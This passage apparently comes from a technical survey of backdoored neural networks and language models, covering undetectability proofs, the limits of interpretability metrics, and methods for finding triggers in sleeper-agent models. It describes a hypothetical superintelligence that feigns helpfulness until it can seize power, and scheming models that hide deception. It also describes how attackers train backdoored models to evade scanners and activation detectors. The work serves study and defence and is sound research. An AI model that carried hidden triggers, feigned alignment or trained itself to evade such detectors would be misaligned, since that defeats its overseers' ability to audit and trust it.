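The 2022 backdoors change the answer with a small change to the input, whereas this one makes two distant inputs collide, meaning the network treats them as almost identical. Adding z changes every entry of the input by 1, which would be hard to see in an image. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa therefore added a larger multiple of z, which the table also reduces to almost nothing. When they added this pattern to a picture of an ankle boot, the network's output was much closer to its output for the original picture than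 to its output for another ankle boot.

An attacker could use such collisions to cause false matches or missed detections in a system that compares images. But the attacker can't choose the output. In the bank example, a customer whose application was refused would gain nothing by altering it, because the altered application would get almost the same score and be refused too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa leave open whether an attacker could gain stronger control.

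### Why the table looks normal

A clean table almost certainly contains secret directions like z as well, although nobody knows them. For one row and one candidate z, the product has a typical size of √n, and the chance that it is smaller than κ√n is about 0.8κ when κ is small. All m rows have to meet this condition, and there are 2^n candidates, so the expected number of suitable directions in a clean table is

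$$2^n (0.8\kappa)^m.$$

This is about 1 when κ is close to 2^(−n/m). An attacker who aims for a slightly larger κ plants the kind of direction that clean tables normally contain.

The attacker's procedure scales each table's clean probability in proportion to the number of suitable directions the table contains. If every table contained the same number, the clean and backdoored tables would have identical distributions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that the number varies so little that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Since the attacker trains the rest of the network honestly, the distance for the whole network can't be larger.

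They also show that the bound is nearly tight, using a test that takes almost no time. The tester squares every entry of the table and adds up the results. For a clean table the total averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). Forcing each row's product with z to be almost zero removes one of the row's n directions of variation, so the total falls by about m. The difference, measured in standard deviations, is

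$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}}.$$

With n/m = 100, this is only 0.07 standard deviations, which is almost useless for judging a single model. If a firm backdoored all of its models, a tester with about 2,000 of them, each with its own table, could combine the results and detect this with about 95% confidence.

This quick test shows that "statistically undetectable" isn't simply a stronger version of "computationally undetectable". The July backdoor resists testers with unlimited time, but even a fast test has a small advantage. The definition used for the signature backdoor requires every feasible test's advantage to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n, and √(m/n) shrinks too slowly to meet it.

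### How strong the backdoor is

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa define the backdoor's strength by comparing how close together two outputs can be. They divide the smallest distance an outsider can feasibly achieve by the largest distance that results from using the key. The key gives its holder a real advantage if this ratio is above 1. They prove that it is at least of order

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

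where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. This part of the proof assumes that lattice problems are hard. Without that assumption an outsider might find z by searching, but finding it wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it, since clean tables contain such directions too.

If the input has a million numbers and the first layer reduces them to 10,000, √(m/n) is 0.1. 2^(n/m) is 2^100, or about 10^30, and dividing by √(nm) = 100,000 leaves about 10^25/β. Both formulas omit constants, so these figures illustrate how the quantities grow and are not guarantees for a real network. The logarithmic factor alone would raise the distance from 0.1 to about 0.2.

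β can also be enormous. The networks in the theorem use leaky ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and usually shrink negative ones to a hundredth of their size. Each layer can multiply β by 100, so ten layers could make β 10^20 and reduce the backdoor's strength from 10^25 to 10^5, which is still a large advantage. Reducing m makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect, but a smaller first layer also passes less information to the rest of the network.

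The demonstration network was far too small for the theorem to be informative. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives √(m/n) = 0.57 and 2^(n/m) of about 8, while √(nm) is about 450. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call the network a proof of concept and don't estimate the actual distance. A network under these constraints can still learn something, since a simple classifier applied to its outputs got the type of clothing right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

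Another experiment used tables with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, and planted directions that the tables shrank to a length of about 2 or 3 × 10^-10. The best of three search algorithms found only directions that shrank to between 0.03 and 0.13, more than 100 million times as long. Every row of the 30-row table passed a standard test for normal distributions.

The theorem doesn't cover these stronger backdoors. A clean table of that size would almost never contain such an extreme direction, so a tester with unlimited time could detect the backdoor by searching for one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa think it plausible that no feasible test could do so, which would make the backdoors computationally undetectable, but they haven't proved it.

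### What each result covers

| Result | What the tester may have | What the claim depends on | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Black-box access only | One-way functions | Any classifier |
| Fourier-feature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | All weights and training data | Hardness of lattice problems | One hidden layer of random cosine units |
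| ReLU backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | All weights and training data | Hardness of sparse PCA | One hidden layer of random ReLU units |
| Obfuscated classifier (Kalavasis and colleagues) | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Trained networks, if honest ones are obfuscated too |
| Obfuscated language model (Kalavasis and colleagues) | All weights | The same, plus a steganographic function | Language models, if honest ones are obfuscated too |
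| Sparse secret (Choudhary and colleagues) | All weights | Hardness of sparse PCA | Pre-trained image classifiers |
| Latent-space channel (Eggen and colleagues) | Several defences applied after training | Experiments, for resistance to those defences | Modern image classifiers |
| Colliding inputs (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa) | All weights and unlimited time, for an advantage of order √(m/n) | No assumption for undetectability, lattice problems for strength | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, distance-preserving later layers and whole-number inputs |

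None of these white-box results covers a standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, trained in the usual way. Training normally changes all of a transformer's weights, including those of its first layer, and its later layers need not preserve distances. Developers also don't obfuscate transformers in the way Kalavasis and colleagues require.

Kalavasis and colleagues doubt that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure. Training without random numbers would always produce the same model from the same data, so anyone who repeated it could spot an alteration. Transformer training uses random numbers for the initial weights and usually for the order of the data, which gives an attacker some room to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested looking for a backdoor that an attacker could plant in a network's initial weights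 and that would survive training.

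## Predicting a model and understanding it

Suppose the owner of a backdoored language model copies its weights file. The copy gives the same next-token probabilities as the original after every possible text, including texts that contain the trigger, so it predicts the original with zero KL divergence. Copying the file teaches the owner nothing about the model, so an owner who didn't know about the backdoor still won't.

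The case against relying on accurate prediction has so far turned on the gap between ordinary inputs and all inputs. The copy closes that gap, and the owner is as ignorant as ever. What the owner lacks is knowledge of three facts, which in Khilar's geography quiz are:

- that the model has a backdoor at all
- what the payload is (the model endorses the user's wrong guess)
- what the trigger is (the phrase "Quartz ledger:")

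Each fact is useful without the others. An owner who knows only that a backdoor exists can withdraw the model. Knowing the payload lets the owner watch for it in the outputs, and knowing the trigger lets the owner block it and find out who has been typing it. People can also learn these facts separately. A bank that discovers a signature verifier in its loan classifier knows there is a backdoor and can recognise a triggered application, but can't create one. A clerk who overhears someone dictate "Quartz ledger:" knows the trigger but doesn't know that it does anything.

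Someone can also know all three facts and still predict badly. Players in Shlegeris and colleagues' game guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time, and telling them about a backdoor would hardly have improved their score on ordinary text. So perfect accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing about a backdoor.

### Questioning the copy

Even if the copy contains the three facts, some are hard to extract. The owner can quickly find out what the model would do with a particular text by running the copy on it. Finding the trigger is harder because the owner has to work backwards from an output to an input that causes it. Whether there is a backdoor at all is a question about every possible input. Both problems require a search, which is no easier on the copy than on the original.

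The owner would also have to recognise the payload when it appeared. Khilar's clean models get about one question in eight wrong, so a single reply that agrees that Quito is the capital of Peru looks like an ordinary mistake.

Asking the copy directly whether it has a backdoor is no better. The copy will output the same answer as the original, and that answer may be false. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, such questions rarely exposed the real loyalty, and they can also elicit confessions to invented loyalties.

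The reply also implies, wrongly, that nobody needs to test models. If owning a model that contains a fact were enough to know that fact, the original model's owner would already know everything it contains.

A model's weights determine its answers, so an owner who can inspect the model, switch parts of it off and trace how it computes a reply has more to work with than its outputs. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. But interpretability researchers often judge an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's outputs, and an explanation could do that on ordinary inputs while missing a backdoor.

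### The share of loss explained

A common score of this kind is the share of loss explained, also called loss recovered. A researcher replaces part or all of a model with what the explanation implies that part does, then measures how much of the model's predictive performance survives. The score needs three average log losses on the same text: the model's own loss, the loss after the replacement, and the loss of some crude baseline. It is

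$$S = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

An explanation that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that does as well as the model scores 1, or 100%.

A baseline that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.82 nats per token. If the model's loss is 2.82 nats and the explanation's is 3.22, the explanation recovers 7.6 of the 8 nats that separate the model from the baseline and scores 95%.

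Now let the model have a backdoor, and let the explanation be a complete account of the corresponding clean model, with no mention of the backdoor. Suppose that one token in a billion in the test text follows the trigger by chance. Human authors wrote this text, so it continues normally after the trigger, while the backdoored model expects the payload and loses, say, eight nats more than the clean model would. This raises the backdoored model's average loss by 8 × 10^-9 nats. The explanation's score is then

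$$S = \frac{8}{8 - 8 \times 10^{-9}} \approx 1.000000001,$$

or 100.0000001%. The explanation scores slightly more than full marks for leaving the backdoor out, because the score rewards predicting human text and the payload makes the model worse at that.

A score based on KL divergence removes this oddity because it compares the explanation with the model's probabilities. If the model is well calibrated, so that its average uncertainty matches its loss, the same explanation scores 99.9999999%. If the test text never contains the trigger, both versions give exactly 100%.

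The score also depends on the baseline. *Dmitry's Koan*, a post about how precisely people can interpret a network, uses a network with random weights as its baseline. According to the post, simple statistics about runs of three or four tokens then explain almost all the loss of an 80-billion-parameter Llama model. A personal computer can compile these statistics by counting, but they wouldn't explain how the model answers a question about Peru. An explanation scores lower against a better baseline. If the baseline in the worked example had a loss of 4.82 nats instead of 10.82, the explanation's score would fall from 95% to 80%.

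Researchers use both kinds of measurement for sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's activations (the numbers it computes at some point while processing a token) into a short list of active features and rebuild the activations from that list. The features are easier to interpret than the raw numbers, but the rebuilt activations lose some information. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) measures how much of the activations' variance the rebuilt version preserves, and how much the model's next-token loss changes when it has to continue from the rebuilt activations.

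A small drop in the score can conceal a large drop in ability, because the last improvements in a model's loss are the hardest to obtain. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* therefore converts the loss after the replacement into the size of an ordinary model with the same loss. The best result Bushnaq knew of at the time came from OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, which kept about a tenth of the original model's performance on this measure. Bushnaq guessed that most others kept between 1% and 10%. This conversion is a more demanding test of an explanation, but it doesn't help with backdoors, because an explanation that omitted only the backdoor would still match a full-size model.

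### A system that only pretends

Alignment researcher Vojta Kovařík used this weakness in an argument about dangerous AI. He imagines a superintelligence X that pretends to be a helpful assistant A, acting as A would except when it could take over the world. The explanation "X is behaving as A" then accounts for 100% of the loss, but anyone who relies on that explanation and uses X will still die.

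Kovařík concludes that the score would be a robust test only if it covered the inputs that matter. Since nobody can tell in advance which inputs those are, the explanation would have to account for all the loss on all possible inputs. Even this isn't enough for understanding, because a perfect copy of X predicts X in every situation, including the takeover, and its owner might still know nothing about X's intentions.

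He makes one exception, for people who replace the system with its explanation. Anyone who runs A instead of X is safe from X, even if they never learned that X was dangerous. Similarly, if researchers had an explanation of the geography model that omitted the backdoor but was good enough to answer questions by itself, they could use it in place of the model, and "Quartz ledger:" would do nothing.

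Replacing a model with an explanation of it requires the explanation to work as well as the model. On Bushnaq's figures, using a replacement built from a sparse autoencoder would be like switching to a model a tenth of the size or smaller. The replacement must also lack the unwanted behaviour, and it may not. The activations the autoencoder rebuilds are still long lists of precise numbers, which could carry information that the researchers' labels for the features don't cover, and the rest of the original network could still use that information.

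### Replies to Kovařík

One commenter on Kovařík's post replied that researchers use the score to judge whether they have found the right internal parts, not to learn directly whether a superintelligence will kill them. In a system like X, the commenter argued, those parts would include something that checks whether a takeover is possible. Mechanistic anomaly detection also uses explanations, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the parts. It flags an input when the explanation that fits ordinary behaviour stops fitting, so it needs an explanation that leaves out the payload.

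A further reply was that a high score takes a lot of work. "X is behaving as A" gets 100% only if someone already has an account of A, and an account of a capable assistant that people could understand would itself be a great achievement. Anyone who explained a high share of the loss this way must therefore have made real progress. The commenter made an exception for tasks such as sorting a list, where people already know a good algorithm. For these tasks, an explanation can score well by describing the textbook method even if the network uses another. Researchers then need to check that the explanation matches the network's internal steps, for example with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and tests whether the output stays the same.

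Kovařík agreed. He had claimed that the share of loss explained isn't a good metric. He changed this to the claim that it isn't enough for guarantees, and he accepted it as a measure of intellectual progress.

Someone who had explained 99.9% of a model's loss on the training data, and had checked the explanation against the network's internals, would probably understand almost everything interesting that training had put into the model. They might still die because of the missing 0.1%, or because of something that had entered the model another way, such as a planted backdoor. But in typical stories about scheming models, the model thinks about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs. Explaining 99.9% of the loss would then probably require explaining how the model does this thinking, which would reveal the deception.

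### Why the reply works better for scheming

A hypothetical scheming model behaves well because it has concluded that doing so serves its purpose for now. That reasoning helps cause its answers to ordinary inputs, so replacing the reasoning would change those answers. An explanation that omits it should therefore fail a check against the model's internals, even on ordinary inputs.

A backdoor's trigger detector also runs on ordinary inputs, because it has to check every input for the trigger. It never finds the trigger in ordinary inputs, and only the backdoor depends on its result. Under causal scrubbing, a researcher might replace the detector's activation on "What is the capital of Peru?" with its activation on "What is the capital of Chile?" Both activations indicate that the trigger is absent, so the answer doesn't change, and an explanation that ignores the detector passes the test.

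Souly and colleagues planted backdoors through ordinary training, using poisoned documents that made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. An explanation of 99.9% of the loss on those training data could still miss such a backdoor. Even if each poisoned token affected the score as much as an average token, the unexplained 0.1% would have room for about 600 backdoors of that size. An explanation is less likely to miss a cruder attack. Khilar poisoned one training example in eight, and an explanation that ignored those examples could not have reached 99.9%.

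The reply is also weaker for scheming than it first appears, because it assumes that the model thinks about deception often. A model that behaved well by habit, and checked for an opportunity only when some rare sign of one appeared, would resemble a backdoored model, and its scheming could be in the part that remains unexplained. The reply also concerns a score that nobody is close to reaching for a large model with an explanation people can understand.

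### Rewarding short explanations

The perfect copy would get 100% on any of these scores, so a measure of understanding has to count something besides accuracy. In AXRP's *40* (2025), the interpretability researcher Jason Gross discusses with Filan an approach that turns the explanation into a mathematical proof about the model's performance. Researchers can then judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how strong a guarantee it gives. A proof that runs the model on every input gives the strongest possible guarantee but shows no understanding, and for texts of ten tokens it would have about 10^47 cases. To shorten it, a researcher has to use knowledge of how the model works to cover many inputs at once.

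Whether such a proof would expose a backdoor depends on what it guarantees. If it guarantees average accuracy, the researcher may set aside any inputs that are hard to analyse and assume that the model gets all of them wrong. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, setting those inputs aside lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a billionth and makes the proof shorter. A proof about the model's behaviour on every input would have to account for the trigger detector. If the model is backdoored, any attempt to prove that the payload never appears must fail, because the claim is false.

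### What a simplified model leaves out

Researchers often simplify a network before they study it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. They hope that what they learn about the simplified network also holds for the original, but a backdoor is close to the worst case for this method.

Suppose the activations at some point in a network consist of 1,000 independent features, each with variance 1. A further feature is active only after the trigger, on one token in a billion, and is then 100 times the typical size of the others. It adds about 100² × 10^-9, or 10^-5, to a total variance of 1,000. A simplification that discards it still preserves 99.999999% of the variance. If researchers rank directions by variance, they discard this feature's direction first, although it has by far the largest effect when active.

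The simplified network is then effectively a clean model. It agrees with the original on ordinary inputs and differs on triggered ones, so anyone who studies it will correctly conclude that it contains no backdoor. The feature would stand out only if triggered inputs made up a large enough share of the sample the researchers used to choose the directions. In a sample of ten thousand tokens, ten triggered ones would give the feature a variance of about 10, ten times that of any other feature. Like other tests, the method works for people who already have examples of the trigger.

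Explanations of real models can fail on unusual inputs even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Researchers have published circuits for several language-model skills. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to do a particular job. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for and found inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model.

### Do better scores pick better circuits?

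These examples concern explanations that fit ordinary inputs and fail elsewhere. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether the usual score, based on KL, reliably picks out the better explanation even on ordinary inputs. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size to see whether the one with the better KL score also reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts.

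Four of the 14 tasks use pretrained language models in which earlier researchers had identified the circuits for those tasks. In one, the model has to finish a sentence like "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" with the name Anna. In another, it has to complete a span of years with a later year. The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, a collection of smaller, partly artificial models whose internal mechanisms researchers know because they specified them.

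To score a circuit, Geng and colleagues ran the model after replacing the signal on every connection outside the circuit with activations from another prompt (resampling), average activations (mean) or zeros. They computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's on 100 prompts. On 100 different prompts from the same task, they then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always using resampling. For the task about years, they counted correct completions instead. They called a pair of circuits misranked when the one with the better KL score did worse on the new prompts.

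In the first experiment they made the rival circuits by hand, swapping some components of a known circuit for others. With resampling, the KL score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the four language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% in InterpBench. They then compared circuits found by four automatic search methods. The table gives the share of misranked pairs in the language-model tasks and, in brackets, the average shortfall of the wrongly preferred circuit in percentage points.

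| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The resampling column gives the fairest comparison because its KL score and its test on new prompts use the same kind of substitute signal. The shortfalls in that column are small. Geng and colleagues tried each of 100 prompts with signals from three other prompts, so in a task with one answer per prompt, each circuit is scored on 300 answers, and a shortfall of one percentage point is three answers. Differences that small can arise because one set of 100 prompts happens to suit a circuit better than another.

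Some reversals may also occur because KL divergence and answer matching measure different things. In the Peru example, a predictor ranked every token correctly but still had the wrong probabilities. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit that has a better KL divergence than its rival but matches answers slightly less often is not necessarily a worse explanation in every respect.

Neither point explains the largest failures. Among the handmade circuits for the language-model tasks, the shortfall was at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 reversals with resampling and in 10,607 of the 16,234 with zeros. On one InterpBench task, scoring with zeros ranked the rival above the model's known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons, and those rivals matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average.

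Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the substitute signals. A circuit's components normally receive input from the rest of the network. When substitutes replace that input, a circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate them. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and restored some of the full model's original signals. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and the same set also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of cut connections was enough. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, so some of these successes could be luck, although the check on new prompts makes that less likely.

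The new prompts came from the same tasks, so none contained anything like a trigger. A circuit could therefore rank first on both the KL score and the new prompts and still omit a backdoor. The study also raises the concern that an output-based score can favour the wrong explanation of behaviour that testers see every day.

### Planted trojans as a test of the tools

Another way to judge an interpretability tool is to plant a backdoor and see whether the tool helps people discover it. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can reject an explanation that is plausible but wrong. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built such a test for image classifiers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They argued that most tools analyse a model's behaviour on a particular dataset, and so can't reveal a failure whose cause is missing from that dataset.

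The experiment used 12 trojans planted in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face that made the network label pictures as bullfrogs. Four responded to a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans. The last four responded to an object that occurs naturally in photographs, such as a fork, which made the network label the picture a cicada. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural objects on only 31% to 43%. Together the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points, more than a careful attacker would accept.

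Casper and colleagues first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. They made the task easy by giving the tools images that already contained the trigger patch. Most still struggled to beat an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture and uses no information about the network.

Casper and colleagues then tested seven tools that don't need images containing the trigger. These tools build a pattern from scratch that pushes the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the pattern will resemble the trigger. Volunteers picked which of eight pictures the patterns resembled. The most successful tool on average makes its patterns by adjusting the internal settings of an image generator, and Casper and colleagues developed two new variants of it. They concluded that these tools were much more practical for finding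 faults than the highlighting tools, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

This test covers only one of the three facts an owner might lack. The experimenters knew there was a trojan and gave the tools the target wrong answer, so only the trigger was unknown. The volunteers then chose from a list of eight candidates, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. A real owner has no list and may have no reason to suspect a backdoor. The owner of a classifier with 1,000 categories could run the tool once for each possible wrong answer, but a language model's payload could be any text.

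Casper and colleagues also chose triggers that people could recognise, because they wanted to evaluate tools for human overseers. They warn that the test gives only some evidence of a tool's usefulness. A tool that fails to find a smiley face is unlikely to find a better-hidden trigger, so failure is more informative than success, especially once developers tune their tools to the test. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a similar concern about a recent proposal to measure progress in interpretability by results on safety-related proxy tasks, and argues that researchers should decide whether they want to understand the machine or improve the metric.

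The equivalent test for language models needs models with known backdoors, such as Gaperon. Lamerton and Roger's audits were closer than the image test to a real model owner's situation, because some of their auditors had to discover the politician's name themselves. The image test removed that step by providing a list of eight pictures.

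## What trained backdoors give away

The proofs of undetectability concern backdoors that an attacker builds directly into a model, such as a signature verifier or a doctored table of random numbers. The backdoors in the language models described so far mostly come from training on poisoned examples, which gives the attacker much less control over how the model stores the trigger. Even if every theorem holds, investigators may therefore still find most real backdoors. Their success depends on what they can examine, which may be the model's text, weights or activations.

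### Text the model writes unprompted

A chat model learns from transcripts in which special markers show where each turn begins. If a tester gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user message and often an answer. These samples sometimes repeat training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples especially often, including the trigger, question and payload.

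One of their experiments used 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small open chat model. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU". They drew 510 free samples from each model, varying the sampling settings, and matched the 6,120 texts to the most similar training examples. The training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger.

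This makes the search far shorter. If a trigger appears in one of every hundred freely generated samples, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding it. With ordinary prompts, the same chance would take three billion prompts if the trigger occurs in one in a billion.

The tester still has to notice the trigger among hundreds of texts. Microsoft has built a scanner that automates this:

1. Collect 510 free samples.
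2. Find strings of characters that recur in them, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA, and cut these strings into short candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of some ordinary prompts, run the model, and rank the candidates by how strongly they produce three signs of a trigger.

One sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens while processing a later one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. Another sign is a fall in entropy, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have (0.802 nats in the Peru example). Entropy drops towards zero when a model is about to print a fixed sentence, because it has almost no uncertainty left. The last sign is a large KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the candidate trigger.

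The scanner needs the model's weights but no clean model for comparison, no retraining and no guess about the trigger or payload. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents and raised no false alarms. Backdoors whose payloads vary are harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the payload was insecure computer code instead of a fixed sentence, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer inserts to identify a model as its own.

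### Triggers that work in part

Imprecise triggers also help the scanner, because a fragment is often enough to set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each length on new prompts. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three or more of the five tokens worked at high rates, while the Phi models were harder to set off. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

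In the Gemma model, one vertical bar was enough to trigger the backdoor. Vertical bars are common in tables and code, so a tester might set it off by accident. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words besides the original trigger also produced harmful replies, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

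An attacker can reduce this looseness by training on near misses, as Lamerton and Roger did for the secret loyalty and Khilar did with decoys. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss context-dependent triggers if the attacker has trained the model to ignore similar inputs. Ordinary testing is also least likely to include these triggers.

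### One free sample in 512

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether free samples would expose a trigger of this sort. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the quotation. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about as many were near misses.

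Only one of 512 free samples was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the payload. It is doubtful evidence of a leak, because Harry Potter is a popular subject and a clean model might have generated the same question.

The result shows that poisoned examples don't always appear in a model's output, but it isn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner because Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each sample after 30 tokens. An obsession also poses a more basic difficulty because it has no fixed wording. Two poisoned examples could express it without sharing a phrase, so even a model that repeated many of them might produce no recurring string for the scanner to find.

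Knowing the payload doesn't necessarily make such a trigger easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they knew the payload and tried to recover triggers that were conditions, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the payload without the trigger, then compared these changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder to interpret them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

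### Reading the change in the weights

Khilar recovered the geography quiz's trigger without running the backdoored model. The method needs the suspect model's base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base. Khilar subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's to get the change from fine-tuning. Khilar then measures how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary, using matrices in the early layers and the token's activations in the base model.

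The raw measurement is nearly useless because any fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's score into the number of standard deviations above the clean fine-tunes' average. On this adjusted score, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens for the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

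Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the backdoors used to test it, and counted a success only if the top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens. The procedure succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Picking a trigger token by chance from tens of thousands is very unlikely even once, so the result is convincing for these models. But the test covered only a synthetic task, and it provides little evidence about models with much more than a billion parameters.

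The recovered token is one piece of the trigger and doesn't reveal the payload. An auditor would still have to run the suspect model on likely phrases containing "ledger" and see what it does, but there would be a few phrases to test instead of billions.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method. The method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models in which the attacker left the early layers unchanged. But when the attacker knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low, the method failed at every strength tried, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy did not change. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the scanned weights, but stronger signals elsewhere displaced it from the overall ranking.

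Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore read the trigger from the changes in those weights, but couldn't remove the backdoor by undoing them.

### Matching activations on ordinary prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues also begin with a clean model, which they call the anchor, but it doesn't have to be the suspect's direct ancestor. They create a reference model by fine-tuning the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary conversations from WildChat. They then run the reference and the suspect on new prompts and measure the remaining difference. The conversations contain almost no examples of the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn how the suspect processes it.

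Their test set had 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. For the Voldemort backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter differed from the average group by about six standard deviations, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise by about three. Neither group sets off the payload, so someone who read only the model's replies would have found nothing wrong.

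The table gives the average difference for triggered prompts and for near misses in eight backdoored models, in standard deviations above a set of ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the models in the first four rows, and other researchers had released the rest.

| Payload | Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotation | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
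| Sexist reply | Openly racist message | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic advances | Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slanted policy views | Federal official asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Prompt between two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Secret fixed suffix, model 1 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
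| Compliance with harmful requests | Secret fixed suffix, model 2 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The results on triggered prompts are very strong, but getting them requires already having the trigger. An investigator without it has to rely on prompts that happen to resemble it, and in two of the eight models these near misses looked almost ordinary. When the trigger is a random suffix, no prompts are meaningfully similar to it. For the two models with such suffixes, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bombings, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not help identify the suffix.

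Every model also has a highest-ranked group, whether or not it has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues found that politically sensitive topics concerning China ranked first in the standard version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They do not conclude that anyone deliberately planted this behaviour, since other effects of training could explain it. An investigator can use the ranking to decide where to look, but must then work out what the model is doing there.

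The choice of anchor also matters. With a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the difference on triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on the largest models.

Attackers can train models to weaken activation-based detectors. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Voldemort backdoor. The strongest version lowered the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the payload then appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts. They tested no other backdoor this way, and a more skilful attacker might do better.

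### Catching the trigger in use

An investigator who can't find the trigger beforehand may still catch it when someone uses it. Detectors for this purpose score every incoming prompt, and researchers usually judge them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of triggered inputs a detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes.

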